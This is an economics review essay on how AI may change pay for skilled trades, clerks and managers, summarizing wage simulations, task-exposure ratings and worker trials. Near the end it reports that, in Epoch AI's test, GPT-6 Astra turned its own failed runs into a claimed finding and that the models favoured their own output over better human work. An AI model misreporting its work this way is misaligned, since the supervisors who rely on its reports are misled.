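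People who stay in office work may not benefit when others leave. In the worked example, cognitive pay falls by 7 percent instead of 12 when some workers move to manual jobs, because the example assumes a fixed amount of AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) instead assumes that companies can build more AI whenever it is profitable. The pay of workers whom AI can replace then depends on the price of AI, regardless of how many of them have left. Their pay falls as AI gets more productive, even though total output grows. If a single company controlled AI and kept its price high, their pay would fall less.

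### Managers who direct AI

Jackson and Kanik divide workers by their relationship to AI instead of by education. AI can replace customer service agents, routine programmers and data analysts, so their pay falls. Engineers and researchers who build AI see their pay grow faster than the economy. Managers, nurses and teachers use AI but neither build it nor compete with it, and their pay grows in line with total output.

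Jackson and Kanik do not list electricians, but electricians fit their description of workers who neither build AI nor compete with it. If electricians belong in that group with managers, pay in both occupations grows at the same rate, and faster than analysts' pay. AI would then narrow the gap between trades and junior office workers but not the gap between trades and managers. This result depends on Jackson and Kanik's assumption that managers belong in that group. A manager who mostly compiles other people's figures would belong with the analysts.

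Managers could fare better if AI lets each of them direct more work. A manager who used to assign projects to six analysts might assign them to a hundred AI agents, and a good decision is worth more when more work depends on it. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that people will still have to decide which problems AI should solve and what it should aim for. Liability is another reason to keep people in charge, since a firm that signs a contract or a safety plan needs someone to answer for it.

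Managers' gains from AI may be limited. Many managers spend much of their time supervising, and if firms employ fewer analysts, they need fewer people to supervise them. One manager directing a hundred agents may also do work that once took five managers, so pay could rise for those who keep their jobs while the occupation shrinks. And people may be useful as directors of AI only for a while. Autor and Thompson recall that teams of people and computers briefly played better chess than either could alone, until the computers improved so much that the human partners no longer helped.

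### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the number of a job's tasks AI can do is a poor guide to the job's pay, because pay also depends on which tasks they are. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people can do it and it pays more. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. The argument depends on the assumption that each worker must do all of a job's remaining tasks, so that the hardest one determines who can enter.

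Their main example is two groups of clerks who did routine work that computers could take over. Accounting software took over the basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Scanners and inventory systems took over stock clerks' pricing and record-keeping and left them with counting and shelving. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

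Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by scoring the vocabulary of the tasks in federal job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. A task scores high if its description uses rare words that belong to a particular field, such as "conduit". An occupation's expertise score is the average for its tasks. When gaining or losing tasks raised an occupation's score by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 percent relative to other occupations. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in the score went with about 5 percent less employment. The link with pay is clear but explains only about 4 percent of the variation in pay growth left after other adjustments.

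Electricians score at about the 75th percentile of all workers, 0.91 standard deviations above average. Suppose their job consists of four equal tasks with these invented scores: tracing faults 2.0, planning circuits 1.2, running cable 0.4, and scheduling and invoicing 0. The average is 0.9. If AI does the scheduling and invoicing, the average rises to 1.2, and pay would rise by about 4 percent, according to Autor and Thompson's estimate for removed tasks. If AI traces the faults instead, the average falls to 0.53, and pay would fall by about 5 percent.

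In lecture slides for MIT (2026), Autor predicts that a job losing a quarter of its tasks will pay more if the lost tasks are easy. The estimates in the paper leave some doubt about that, because losing a quarter of a job's tasks also reduces pay by about 6 percent, whatever the tasks' difficulty. That would more than cancel the electrician's 4 percent gain from handing over the paperwork, and would bring the loss from handing over fault-finding to about 11 percent. The 6 percent figure is imprecise, however, and the true effect could be zero.

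AI could affect more of a tradesperson's job than its reputation as physical work suggests. Of the six tasks that Autor and Thompson list for a plumber, only fixing pipes is mainly physical. The others are diagnosing problems, estimating costs, ordering supplies, scheduling visits and explaining things to customers. Software can take over the ordering and scheduling without making the job easier to enter. But Autor and Thompson also say AI tools could open the skilled trades to more people. If a phone camera could identify a fault and guide a novice through the repair, there would be more plumbers and they would earn less, even without robots doing the repairs. Licensing would slow this by keeping out novices who could do the work with AI's help. Autor and Thompson expect doctors to resist in the same way if AI lets nurses diagnose patients.

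A manager's easy tasks include writing status reports and arranging meetings, and the hard ones include judging people and making decisions with poor information. AI is already good at writing the reports. If it takes over only the easy tasks, the theory predicts higher pay for managers and fewer people able to do the job. For a junior analyst, though, writing the report is the hard task. Autor and Thompson describe a similar split in software, where senior engineers gain when AI writes basic code and junior engineers lose the work that was their main skill. They cite a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI can also raise the pay of more knowledgeable workers and lower that of less knowledgeable ones.

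The evidence is weakest for managers. Among managerial jobs, a higher expertise score goes with slightly lower pay, which Autor and Thompson blame on vague task descriptions such as "prepare plans". They suspect that changes in the scores over time are more reliable. They also could not tell whether pay in an occupation rose because the same people got raises or because less skilled workers left.

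Autor and Thompson's model also assumes that when workers in a job become more productive, demand for their output rises enough to keep their pay from falling. If companies need only a limited number of plans and budgets, making managers faster could reduce both their number and their pay. Autor and Thompson accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers did not need more of their output, rather than because few people could still do the job.

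In the model, pay in a skilled job rises as machines work their way up from its easiest tasks, then drops abruptly when they can do the hardest one. Anyone can then do the tasks that remain, so the job pays no more than other unskilled work. Managers' pay could therefore rise in the early years of AI and still fall sharply later.

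## Simulations of AI's effect on wages

When AI makes a job easier to enter, how far pay falls depends on how many people nearly have the skills it needs. Several economists have estimated this by listing the tasks in each job and the skills each task needs, then using workers' career records to calculate how much a lack of skill lowers pay. To simulate AI's effect, they change what machines can do, let simulated workers choose their jobs again, and recalculate wages. The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the assumptions about AI, most of which come from ratings rather than observed use.

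### Matching workers to tasks

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, track five skills: manual, math, social, technical and verbal. Their data come from a survey that has followed the same Americans through their careers since 1979. Participants took a military aptitude test. The manual score comes from its questions about cars, workshop tools and mechanics, and the technical score from its questions about science and electronics. The social score comes from questionnaires about sociability and self-esteem.

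O*NET, a federal database, lists 19,530 tasks in 974 occupations, but it rates the skills needed by occupation, not by task. The researchers asked language models to rate the skills needed for every task on O*NET's seven-point scale. Averaged by occupation, these ratings correlate with the official ones at between 0.79 and 0.93. The models may have seen the official ratings in training, so a better check is a comparison with two human experts on 200 ratings for economists' tasks. The models' average ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.70.

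In the model, a worker's productivity in a task is

productivity = general skill × exp(−0.044 × sum of squared shortfalls)

A shortfall is the number of points by which a worker's skill is below what the task needs, or zero if the worker has enough. Being one point short in one skill lowers a worker's output by 4.3 percent, and being two points short lowers it by 16 percent. General skill raises productivity in every task, including easy ones.

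Each simulated worker chooses among 93 occupations every year from age 25 to 64. The choice depends on pay, how pleasant the job is, what the worker would learn there, and the cost of switching, which the researchers estimate at about 29 percent of a year's pay. Workers learn by doing tasks somewhat above their current level, but learn little from tasks far above it.

The model closely reproduces average pay by occupation. It predicts moves between broad groups of jobs fairly well (a correlation of 0.56 with actual moves) but moves between detailed occupations poorly (0.20). It also understates inequality, partly because it leaves out differences by region, race and sex. Someone at the 90th percentile earns 2.96 times as much as someone at the 10th in the model, compared with 4.01 times in the survey.

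### Augmentation, automation and simplification

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI can change a task in three ways. Augmentation makes everyone faster at the task. With automation, AI does the task by itself. Simplification lowers the skill the task requires, which helps only people who didn't have enough of that skill.

Suppose a task needs a verbal skill of 5, and two workers have skills of 5 and 3. The weaker worker is two points short and loses 16 percent of potential output. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, the weaker worker is one point short and loses 4.3 percent, so that worker's output rises by 14 percent. The stronger worker's output does not change. Simplification therefore narrows pay gaps within a job and lets people compete for jobs that were too hard for them.

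Language models also rated how generative AI could affect each task if it improved slowly, moderately or rapidly. In the moderate scenario, AI saves an average of about 25 percent of the time a task takes and most often lowers a skill requirement by one point. It can fully take over 14 percent of tasks in the slow scenario, 22 percent in the moderate one and 37 percent in the rapid one.

The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 13 percent with slow AI progress, 24 percent with moderate progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. Average wages rise by 28 percent in the moderate scenario, but workers at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing. These figures compare the economy before AI with one that has fully adjusted to it, an adjustment that could take decades.

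In the simulations, augmentation alone raises average wages by 22 percent, and automation alone raises them by 8 percent. Simplification alone lowers them by 3 percent, because people who do easier tasks learn less. But simplification also causes the fall in inequality, and without it inequality would rise slightly.

In the basic two-input example, the pay gap narrowed when AI replaced office workers and widened when AI augmented them. Both effects are weak in the simulations, partly because the elasticity of substitution between occupations is only 1.57. At that value, if workers in one job become 10 percent more productive than others, their relative pay rises only about 3.5 percent, even before new workers move into the job. Most of the benefit goes to customers through lower prices.

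Job advertisements provide some of the evidence for simplification. After ChatGPT's release, the language in postings became less specialized in the occupations rated most open to simplification. By early 2026, specialization had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of predicted simplification, and there was no such trend before 2022. However, a change in which employers were hiring could have produced the same pattern.

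The ratings are less certain for more advanced AI. Two of the language models agreed on whether AI could take over a task in 84 percent of cases in the slow scenario, but in only 72 percent in the rapid scenario. The main results use ratings from Qwen 2.5, a model from 2024.

### Higher pay in the trades or a way out of them

In the simulation, low-paid workers gain both because their own jobs pay more and because AI helps them qualify for better ones. Average pay rises more in cleaning and building maintenance than in any other group, while employment there falls. Presumably many cleaners move to jobs that AI has made easier, and employers have to pay more to keep the rest.

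Science and engineering jobs have the largest gains in employment share and the largest falls in average pay, because AI simplifies the work and lets in less skilled workers who compete with the people already there. Few of the workers who change occupations can be going into routine office work, since total pay falls in office support and in business and finance, and financial clerks do worst of all 93 occupations.

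Total pay in construction rises by about 50 percent, compared with 28 percent across all jobs. Total pay is average pay multiplied by the number of workers, so wages in the trades could rise by much less. If the number of construction workers stayed the same, their average pay would rise by about 50 percent. If their pay rose only as fast as everyone else's, employment would have to grow by about 18 percent, and electricians would gain nothing relative to the typical worker. The ratings do suggest that the trades would stay hard to enter, because AI simplifies repair, installation and equipment maintenance less than any other skills.

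An electrician who becomes an engineering technician may earn more, but that does not directly raise electricians' pay. If most of the gain came from such moves, AI could reduce inequality without making the trades better paid. The moves could still raise pay for the electricians who stay by making them scarcer.

The 90–10 ratio is also a poor guide to the pay gap between the trades and management. The simulated gains are largest at the bottom and shrink toward the top. Plumbers and typical managers both earn more than the median, so the gap between them would probably narrow by much less than 24 percent.

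Managers rank 17th of the 22 major occupational groups for growth in total pay, while construction ranks second and repair third. Among the 93 detailed occupations, top executives rank 11th, but managers of departments such as finance and human resources rank 84th. Management analysts, whom official statistics do not count as managers, are in a group whose employment falls by 3 percent and whose pay stays flat while average pay rises by 28 percent.

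All five skills lose some value, but manual and math skills lose the least and verbal skills the most. Degrees in mechanics, engineering or architecture gain value relative to degrees in law or philosophy. SIEPR's *Study*, a summary by the Stanford institute that supported the research, describes gains of 15 to 45 percent as extra lifetime earnings for lower-skilled workers. In the paper, that range covers current workers in general and measures gains in their overall welfare, expressed as the permanent raise that would benefit them equally.

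### Different results for people in the same job

In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) look more closely at differences between workers in the same occupation. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that one person has to do, including tasks the person is bad at. When AI takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others.

They group O*NET's tasks into 38 types and use a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each. They infer skills from people's pay and choice of job in the same 1979 survey, rather than from test scores. For example, software engineers and economists both write code, but economists also write prose. If someone has held both jobs, their pay as an engineer shows how well they code, and their pay as an economist then shows how well they write.

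A worker's log wage is roughly the average of the worker's skills, weighted by the time the job spends on each task. If AI takes over one task, the wage changes by

change in log wage = change for the whole occupation + time share of the task × (average skill in the other tasks − skill in the task)

Two hypothetical clerks, Ana and Ben, each spend 40 percent of their time processing records and the rest dealing with customers. Ana has a log skill of 3.2 with records and 2.8 with customers, and Ben has the reverse. If AI takes over the records, Ana's log wage changes by 0.4 × (2.8 − 3.2) = −0.16, a pay cut of about 15 percent. Ben's rises by 0.16, or about 17 percent. Both clerks have the same job exposure, and any wage change for the whole occupation would be added to these individual changes.

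Freund and Mann simulate full automation of processing and analyzing records, the type of task most exposed to language models according to outside ratings. Average pay rises most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks and information clerks, but workers already in those jobs lose on average. Clerks who were especially good with records leave for other occupations and take pay cuts, while those who are better with customers or at coordinating work tend to stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who enter the occupation because it no longer requires skill with records. Official average pay for clerks could therefore rise even though many former clerks are worse off.

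*How much of your job will AI take over?* (McKay, 2026) reports Mann's view that AI could lead people to change occupations more often than earlier automation did. Skill with records varies more between people than skill at routine physical tasks, partly because it takes years of education or experience, so people gain more from moving to a better-suited job.

The simulation probably exaggerates these moves between occupations. Only 18 percent of its workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 percent in the survey, because changing jobs costs nothing in the model. The researchers accept that this may overstate the gains of people who switch. Simulated workers also can't learn new skills, so the results apply best to the first three to five years.

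The 2025 version shows little about the trades because it holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. Cheaper office work therefore does not raise the demand for wiring, and an electrician whose job involves no record processing gains nothing by remaining an electrician.

Freund and Mann (2026) remove that restriction in a revised version and let AI take over part of every type of task, according to its exposure rating. People in moderately exposed occupations now gain on average, and people in highly exposed ones lose. Some of the largest losses are among people who stay in their occupation, because AI lowers what they could earn in the other jobs they would be likely to take. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

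The return to social skills and non-routine manual skills rises, while the return to analytical skills falls. The presentation sums up the manual result as "skilled trades are AI-proof", but the result follows largely from the scenario covering only language models. Non-routine manual skill also includes cleaning, so the increase is not specific to electricians. The model has some historical support. When the researchers changed the task mix from that of the years before 2000 to that of the years after, the model reproduced the decline in middle-paid jobs.

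### When cheaper work pays less

Whether workers in an exposed job lose ground also depends on customers. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, derive a short formula for a simple version of their model:

change in log relative wage = (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) × change in log relative cost

Here σ measures how readily employers replace workers with machines within a job, ψ how much more of the job's output customers buy when it gets cheaper, and κ how easily workers change occupations. Suppose AI cuts the cost of clerical work by 10 log points relative to electrical work. If σ is 2, ψ is 1 and κ is 2, clerks' relative pay falls by about 3 percent. If σ is 1 and ψ is 2, while κ is still 2, customers buy so much more clerical work that clerks' relative pay rises by about 5 percent. If σ is 2 and ψ is 1 but κ is 10, clerks' relative pay falls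 by less than 1 percent, because clerks leave easily and those who remain become scarcer.

Carpena and Galle's simulation, which uses elasticities taken partly from data on workers' moves, finds that real wages rise in every occupation. Scientific technicians and administrative services workers gain least. When the model includes unemployment, total real income rises by 8.7 percent, and half of that increase comes from longer hours and more people in work. High school dropouts gain most, and the payoff to education falls modestly.

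In the simulations, many workers change jobs but relative wages change less, because workers leaving jobs exposed to AI spread the effect on wages to less exposed jobs, including the trades.

### Supervision, adoption costs and income from capital

The main simulations by Althoff and Reichardt assume that everyone uses AI, but in practice less educated workers have been slower to adopt it. To account for this, Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting AI, estimated from surveys of use at work in 2024. The cost ranges from 22 percent of a worker's output for the fastest learners to 28 percent for the slowest. With this cost included, employers adopt AI for a worker only if the gain exceeds it.

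With these costs, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent in the moderate scenario, but the average wage gain drops from 28 percent to 0.3 percent, so some workers' wages must fall. Costs in later years will probably be lower than those measured in 2024, because tools get easier to use and firms learn how to organize work around them.

*The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (Hidalgo-Pérez, 2026) models an economy in which workers must check AI's output for errors. Checking gets harder as AI improves, because its work becomes more sophisticated. In the model, workers below a threshold of expertise spend more time finding the errors than AI saves them, so only those above it benefit, and inequality rises sharply.

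Expertise also loses value faster when AI improves faster, so workers have to keep learning. Workers with savings and secure jobs (the expert group) can spend up to half their working time on it, while those without (the vulnerable group) can spend at most 8 percent. Over ten simulated years, real pay rises by 13.5 percent for the expert group and falls by 28.7 percent for the vulnerable group, which raises the ratio of expert to vulnerable pay from 1.33 to 2.12.

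This model covers only jobs that are highly exposed to AI, which excludes electricians. Suppose a manager earning $90,000 belongs to the expert group, a junior analyst earning $60,000 belongs to the vulnerable group, and an electrician's pay stays at $60,000. After ten years, the manager earns about $102,000 and the analyst about $43,000. The electrician then earns about $17,000 more than the analyst, but the manager's lead over the electrician has grown from 50 to 70 percent.

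The size of this effect is uncertain. Hidalgo-Pérez set several key values, including the cost of checking and the limits on learning time, instead of estimating them from data on careers and wages. The model also takes its rate of AI progress from a benchmark measure that doubles about every ten months, and converts that rate directly into faster loss of expertise. A lawyer's or engineer's knowledge may become obsolete much more slowly than AI improves on benchmarks.

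Wage simulations also leave out what AI's owners earn. In the model by Althoff and Reichardt, workers receive all of an occupation's revenue before AI arrives. In the moderate scenario, AI takes over 22 percent of tasks at 73 percent of what workers would cost. Their formula implies that about a fifth of the revenue from a job with that share of automated tasks would go to AI suppliers. Managers paid partly in shares would receive some of that income, which wage data would not show.

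### Comparing the assumptions

The table gives the predicted changes for the groups closest to skilled trades, clerks and managers. Most of the models do not have reported results for all three.

| Model | What AI does | Physical tasks | Trades | Clerks and junior office workers | Managers and senior office workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Reichardt, moderate scenario | Speeds up, takes over and simplifies tasks | Mostly stay human | Total pay in construction up about 50% | Total pay in office support falls | Total pay grows less than in most groups |
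| Freund and Mann, 2025 | Takes over record processing | Stay human | No gain for those who stay, if the job has no record processing | Average pay rises, but existing clerks lose on average | Not reported separately |
| Freund and Mann, 2026 | Takes over part of each exposed task | Mostly stay human | Return to non-routine manual skill rises | Highly exposed workers lose on average | Return to social skill rises, to analytical skill falls |
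| Carpena and Galle | Makes each occupation's machines more productive | Little affected | Real pay rises | Real pay rises least | Not reported separately |
| Hidalgo-Pérez | Helps experts, but costs others more to check than it saves | Outside the model | Not covered | Vulnerable group's pay falls 28.7% | Expert group's pay rises 13.5% |

None of these models includes robots doing a plumber's work. Their broadly favorable results for the trades mostly follow from the assumption that AI will stay much better at office work than at physical work, so they are not independent evidence that the trades are safe. The projection by Liu and colleagues, in which managers lose ground to middle-skill workers, rests on the same assumption.

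The simulations disagree about inequality mainly because they make different assumptions about whether AI reduces the skill a task needs. Althoff and Reichardt assume that it does, so a less experienced worker with AI can do more of what an expert does, and the expert's premium shrinks. Hidalgo-Pérez assumes that using AI well takes expertise, so the premium grows. Managers' pay depends heavily on which is right, because much of their work is judging plans and reports produced by other people or, now, by AI. If a junior employee with AI can judge this work nearly as well, more people can compete for management jobs, but if only an experienced manager can spot the errors, each manager becomes more valuable.

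AI could also simplify work in the trades, as Autor and Thompson suggest. In the ratings used by Althoff and Reichardt, AI does little to lower the skill that repairs require. If those ratings underestimate AI's effect, electricians would gain less than predicted.

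## Task ratings and experiments on office work

Forecasts of AI's effect on pay usually start from judgments about which tasks AI can do. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) contains an influential set of these judgments, and Liu and colleagues used a later version as an alternative in their projection for managers.

### How raters score a job

Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 tasks from O*NET. For each one, they asked whether access to a language model would cut the time the task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. If a chatbot alone would do that, the task is directly exposed. If someone would first have to build extra software around the model, the task is exposed through software and counts half as much. A job's score is then

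score = (directly exposed tasks + 0.5 × tasks exposed through software) / all tasks

There is also a lower bound, which ignores the software tasks, and an upper bound, which counts them in full.

Autor and Thompson list six tasks for a plumber. Suppose a rater decides that new software could halve the time spent on estimating costs, ordering supplies and scheduling visits, but not on the other three. Each task it speeds up counts as half, so the plumber's score is 1.5 / 6, or 0.25. As in the patent study by Liu and colleagues, every task has the same weight, however long it takes. Eloundou and colleagues found that weighting tasks by their official importance changed their overall results little, but they admit that equal weights give some odd scores, such as a fairly high one for barbers.

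The table gives average scores for occupations grouped by the training a new worker needs on the job. The apprenticeship group includes electricians and plumbers. Most jobs that need a degree but no further training are in the last row.

| Training on the job | Median annual pay | Score from people | Score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship | $55,995 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Short-term | $33,370 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
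| Moderate-term | $46,880 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Long-term | $48,925 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Internship or residency | $77,110 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| None | $77,440 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Bookkeeping is at the opposite extreme from the trades. On the upper-bound measure, human raters considered every task of a tax preparer exposed, and GPT-4's ratings gave the same result for accountants and auditors.

Managers' jobs are harder to score. Financial managers and investment fund managers were among the five occupations whose scores varied most. Both the human raters and GPT-4 had trouble rating meetings and negotiations, where AI could help only if several people changed their habits, and decision-making and counseling, where rules or customs call for a human. A general manager spends much of the week on such tasks, so any single score for the job is uncertain.

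The raters also knew more about AI than about the jobs. They were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models. On the half-weight measure, people and GPT-4 agreed on about 66 percent of ratings. When GPT-4 rated the tasks twice with slightly different instructions, its two sets of ratings matched 76 percent of the time.

### An index built on Moravec's paradox

Ratings of what current AI can do go out of date quickly. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to avoid this by rating features of the tasks themselves, following Erdil's account of Moravec's paradox. The index has four criteria:

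- how much trained workers differ in how well they do the task;
- how many digital examples of the task exist;
- how little unspoken, experience-based knowledge it takes;
- how little it relies on things the human brain does efficiently, such as handling objects and reading other people.

The first criterion follows from Moravec's evolutionary explanation: people should differ most at recent skills such as mathematics, which are easier for machines.

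Three language models scored about 19,000 tasks from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and Schaal averaged their scores. Of ten broad job groups, management was the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least. Electrical power-line installers were among the five least exposed occupations.

Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Both used O*NET's task lists and relied on language models as raters, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Schaal's instructions also included sample answers, which on the fourth criterion gave repairing household plumbing a 0 and directing a company's departments a 1. Schaal told the models not to rely on them too heavily, but the samples still pointed toward ranking managers above plumbers.

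Job titles sometimes seem to have influenced the models' ratings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated nearly every job with "technician" in its name as much more exposed than the other two models did, which helped put pharmacy technicians among the five most exposed occupations.

Well-paid jobs tend to need more experience-based knowledge, so they score lower on the third criterion but higher on the other three. Averaging the four criteria hides this difference. A senior manager and a junior analyst could have the same average even though only the manager has experience that is hard for AI to copy.

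Earlier rankings of jobs are another reason for caution. Schaal's scores are negatively correlated with a 2017 index by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated how easily computers could take over each job. Someone who chose a career to avoid its top-ranked jobs may have moved toward those that newer indexes rate as most exposed.

### Why exposure does not predict pay

Higher-paid occupations tend to have higher AI exposure scores. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several exposure measures and found increasing agreement on this pattern. The skilled trades are an exception. Apprenticeship jobs pay about two-thirds more than jobs with short-term training but have about a fifth of their exposure.

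Schaal concludes that AI could reduce wage inequality, leaving aside income from capital, by replacing well-paid cognitive work. But Eloundou and colleagues deliberately defined exposure to cover both tools that help workers and tools that replace them, which can move the pay gap in opposite directions, as in the two-input example.

*Augmented Human Capital* (Espinal Maya, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate 18,796 tasks from 0 to 100 on how much AI could help a person do them and, separately, on how far AI could replace the person. The average was 48.8 for help and 39.7 for replacement. The most common kind of help was supporting decisions, at 46 percent of tasks, and the model classed 9 percent as pure replacement.

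The scores for help, averaged by occupation, have a correlation of 0.79 with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Schaal and Espinal Maya therefore rank jobs in broadly similar ways but draw opposite conclusions. AI would narrow the pay gap between managers and electricians if high scores indicate replacement, as Schaal argues, but could widen it if they mostly indicate help, as Espinal Maya argues.

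The ratings can't settle this, because they are only a model's estimates. When a second Claude model rated a fifth of the tasks again, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.76, but their averages differed by 8.6 points. That is nearly as large as the gap between the average help scores for public administration (50.0) and construction (39.5).

Pay also depends on things that raters do not consider. CSEP's *Which jobs are at risk from AI?* evaluates an exposure dashboard made by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and notes that the dashboard's scores omit regulatory barriers and how much more customers would buy if prices fell. Both can protect a worker's pay even when exposure is high, as licensing might for electricians.

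The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now publishes a combined AI exposure rating for 831 occupations. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the rating draws on five sources, including Eloundou and colleagues. BLS ranks occupations within each source and sorts them into four groups, from low to very high. It says the categories do not forecast wages, employment or productivity. The categories are relative, so an occupation can be "low" simply because others are more exposed.

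### What people use AI for

Three of the five sources in the BLS categories estimate what AI could do, based on models available by mid-2023. The other two use records of what people asked AI to do.

Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic, built an exposure measure in 2026 to compare AI's potential with its use. They matched work-related requests to Claude, both from conversations and from other companies' software, to O*NET tasks. They counted a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as one that AI could speed up. Tasks that users mostly hand over to Claude get more weight than tasks they do with its help, so the measure is closer to measuring displacement than an ordinary exposure score is.

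The comparison counts Claude use only for tasks that are exposed in theory. It can therefore identify tasks that AI could speed up but people do not yet use Claude for, but it misses any use of Claude for tasks the 2023 raters thought AI could not help with. For example, if electricians now ask Claude to interpret photographs of old wiring, their requests would not count if the raters considered that task unexposed.

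Microsoft researchers built the other measure from conversations with the company's Copilot assistant, accounting for how often the AI succeeded and how much of the activity it could do. Schaal reports a correlation above 0.7 between Copilot use and the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. This supports those ratings better than Anthropic's measure could, because the Copilot measure does not use them to decide which tasks to count.

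Neither company knows for certain what job its users do. BLS points out that the data include any request that matches an occupation's tasks, no matter who made it. A small business owner who asks for help with the accounts could therefore raise the measured AI use for bookkeepers, even if no bookkeeper uses it. The owner's request might replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work, while the same request from a bookkeeper might make that hour more productive.

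### Trials with workers

The first well-known trials, in 2023, found that AI helped weaker workers most. Schaal describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time people spent on work-related writing by 0.8 standard deviations and raised its quality by 0.4, with less skilled writers gaining more. Espinal Maya cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI raised customer support agents' productivity by 14 percent on average, with novices gaining most.

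A trial with small business owners in Kenya had a different result. According to Schaal, Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some of them a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, then measured revenue and profits. Owners who had been doing well improved by 0.20 standard deviations, while those who had been doing badly got worse by 0.11. Schaal suggests that weaker owners may have asked for help with harder problems, and stronger ones may have had the experience to use the advice well.

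Running a small business is closer to management than writing an assigned text is. The owners had to decide which problem to work on and whether the advice suited their shop, while in the writing trial the researchers chose the task. If managers respond as the owners did, AI would widen pay differences among managers. Their average pay could stay the same, and so could the typical manager's pay lead over an electrician.

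Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed the experiments published up to September 2025. AI raised productivity by roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. The gains were generally smaller when researchers studied ordinary workplaces without assigning the tool at random. Novices usually gained most on simple tasks, but some of them submitted the AI's text unchanged. An employer could soon do without a worker who adds nothing to the AI's answer, so a large gain for novices in a trial does not mean their pay will rise.

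On complex tasks, some studies found larger gains for weaker workers and others for stronger ones. Planning next year's staffing would probably count as complex under the review's definition, because it takes a lot of knowledge and context and depends on other plans. So would deciding whom to hire for a new role or which project to give a struggling employee. Over 70 percent of the experiments in the review used simple tasks, so they provide much more evidence about a clerk's work than a manager's.

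In open-source software projects, programmers with AI spent more time writing code and less time managing projects. If AI also reduces the need for coordination elsewhere, firms may need fewer managers. But companies have often changed little about how they organize work, even when individual employees became more productive. People also gained more from AI when they knew the project well and judged their own abilities accurately, which may favor experienced managers over new ones.

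### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Some experiments measure how much AI helps workers. In others, researchers give AI a whole assignment and compare the result with what a paid professional would deliver. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran this second kind of test on its own staff's work in 2026.

In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

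The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that took judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

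A supervisor who did not know how to run such an experiment might have believed that report. This supports Hidalgo-Pérez's assumption that checking AI's work takes expertise, which would make an experienced manager more valuable. This is only one example, though, and Epoch did not measure how long its staff took to find the mistake.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on the index. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor in analyzing a data center.

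In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious weakness in a tool for managers, who have to judge other people's work. A manager who let AI choose between its own plan and an employee's might often get the worse plan.

The time AI saves depends on how long its work takes to correct, so a score of 65 percent does not mean that AI cuts working time by 65 percent. Suppose an employee takes ten hours to write a research plan. If correcting the AI's draft takes four hours, the employer saves six. If an error undermines the whole plan, correcting it could take longer than starting again. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements.

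The results come from one small organization whose staff chose the tasks and graded them, and research is only part of what office workers do. Epoch also tested AI working without a person, so the results don't measure how much it helps people. An analyst might produce much better work with Fable 5.2 than without it, even though the model cannot yet do the assignment alone.

The threshold can also shift quickly. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

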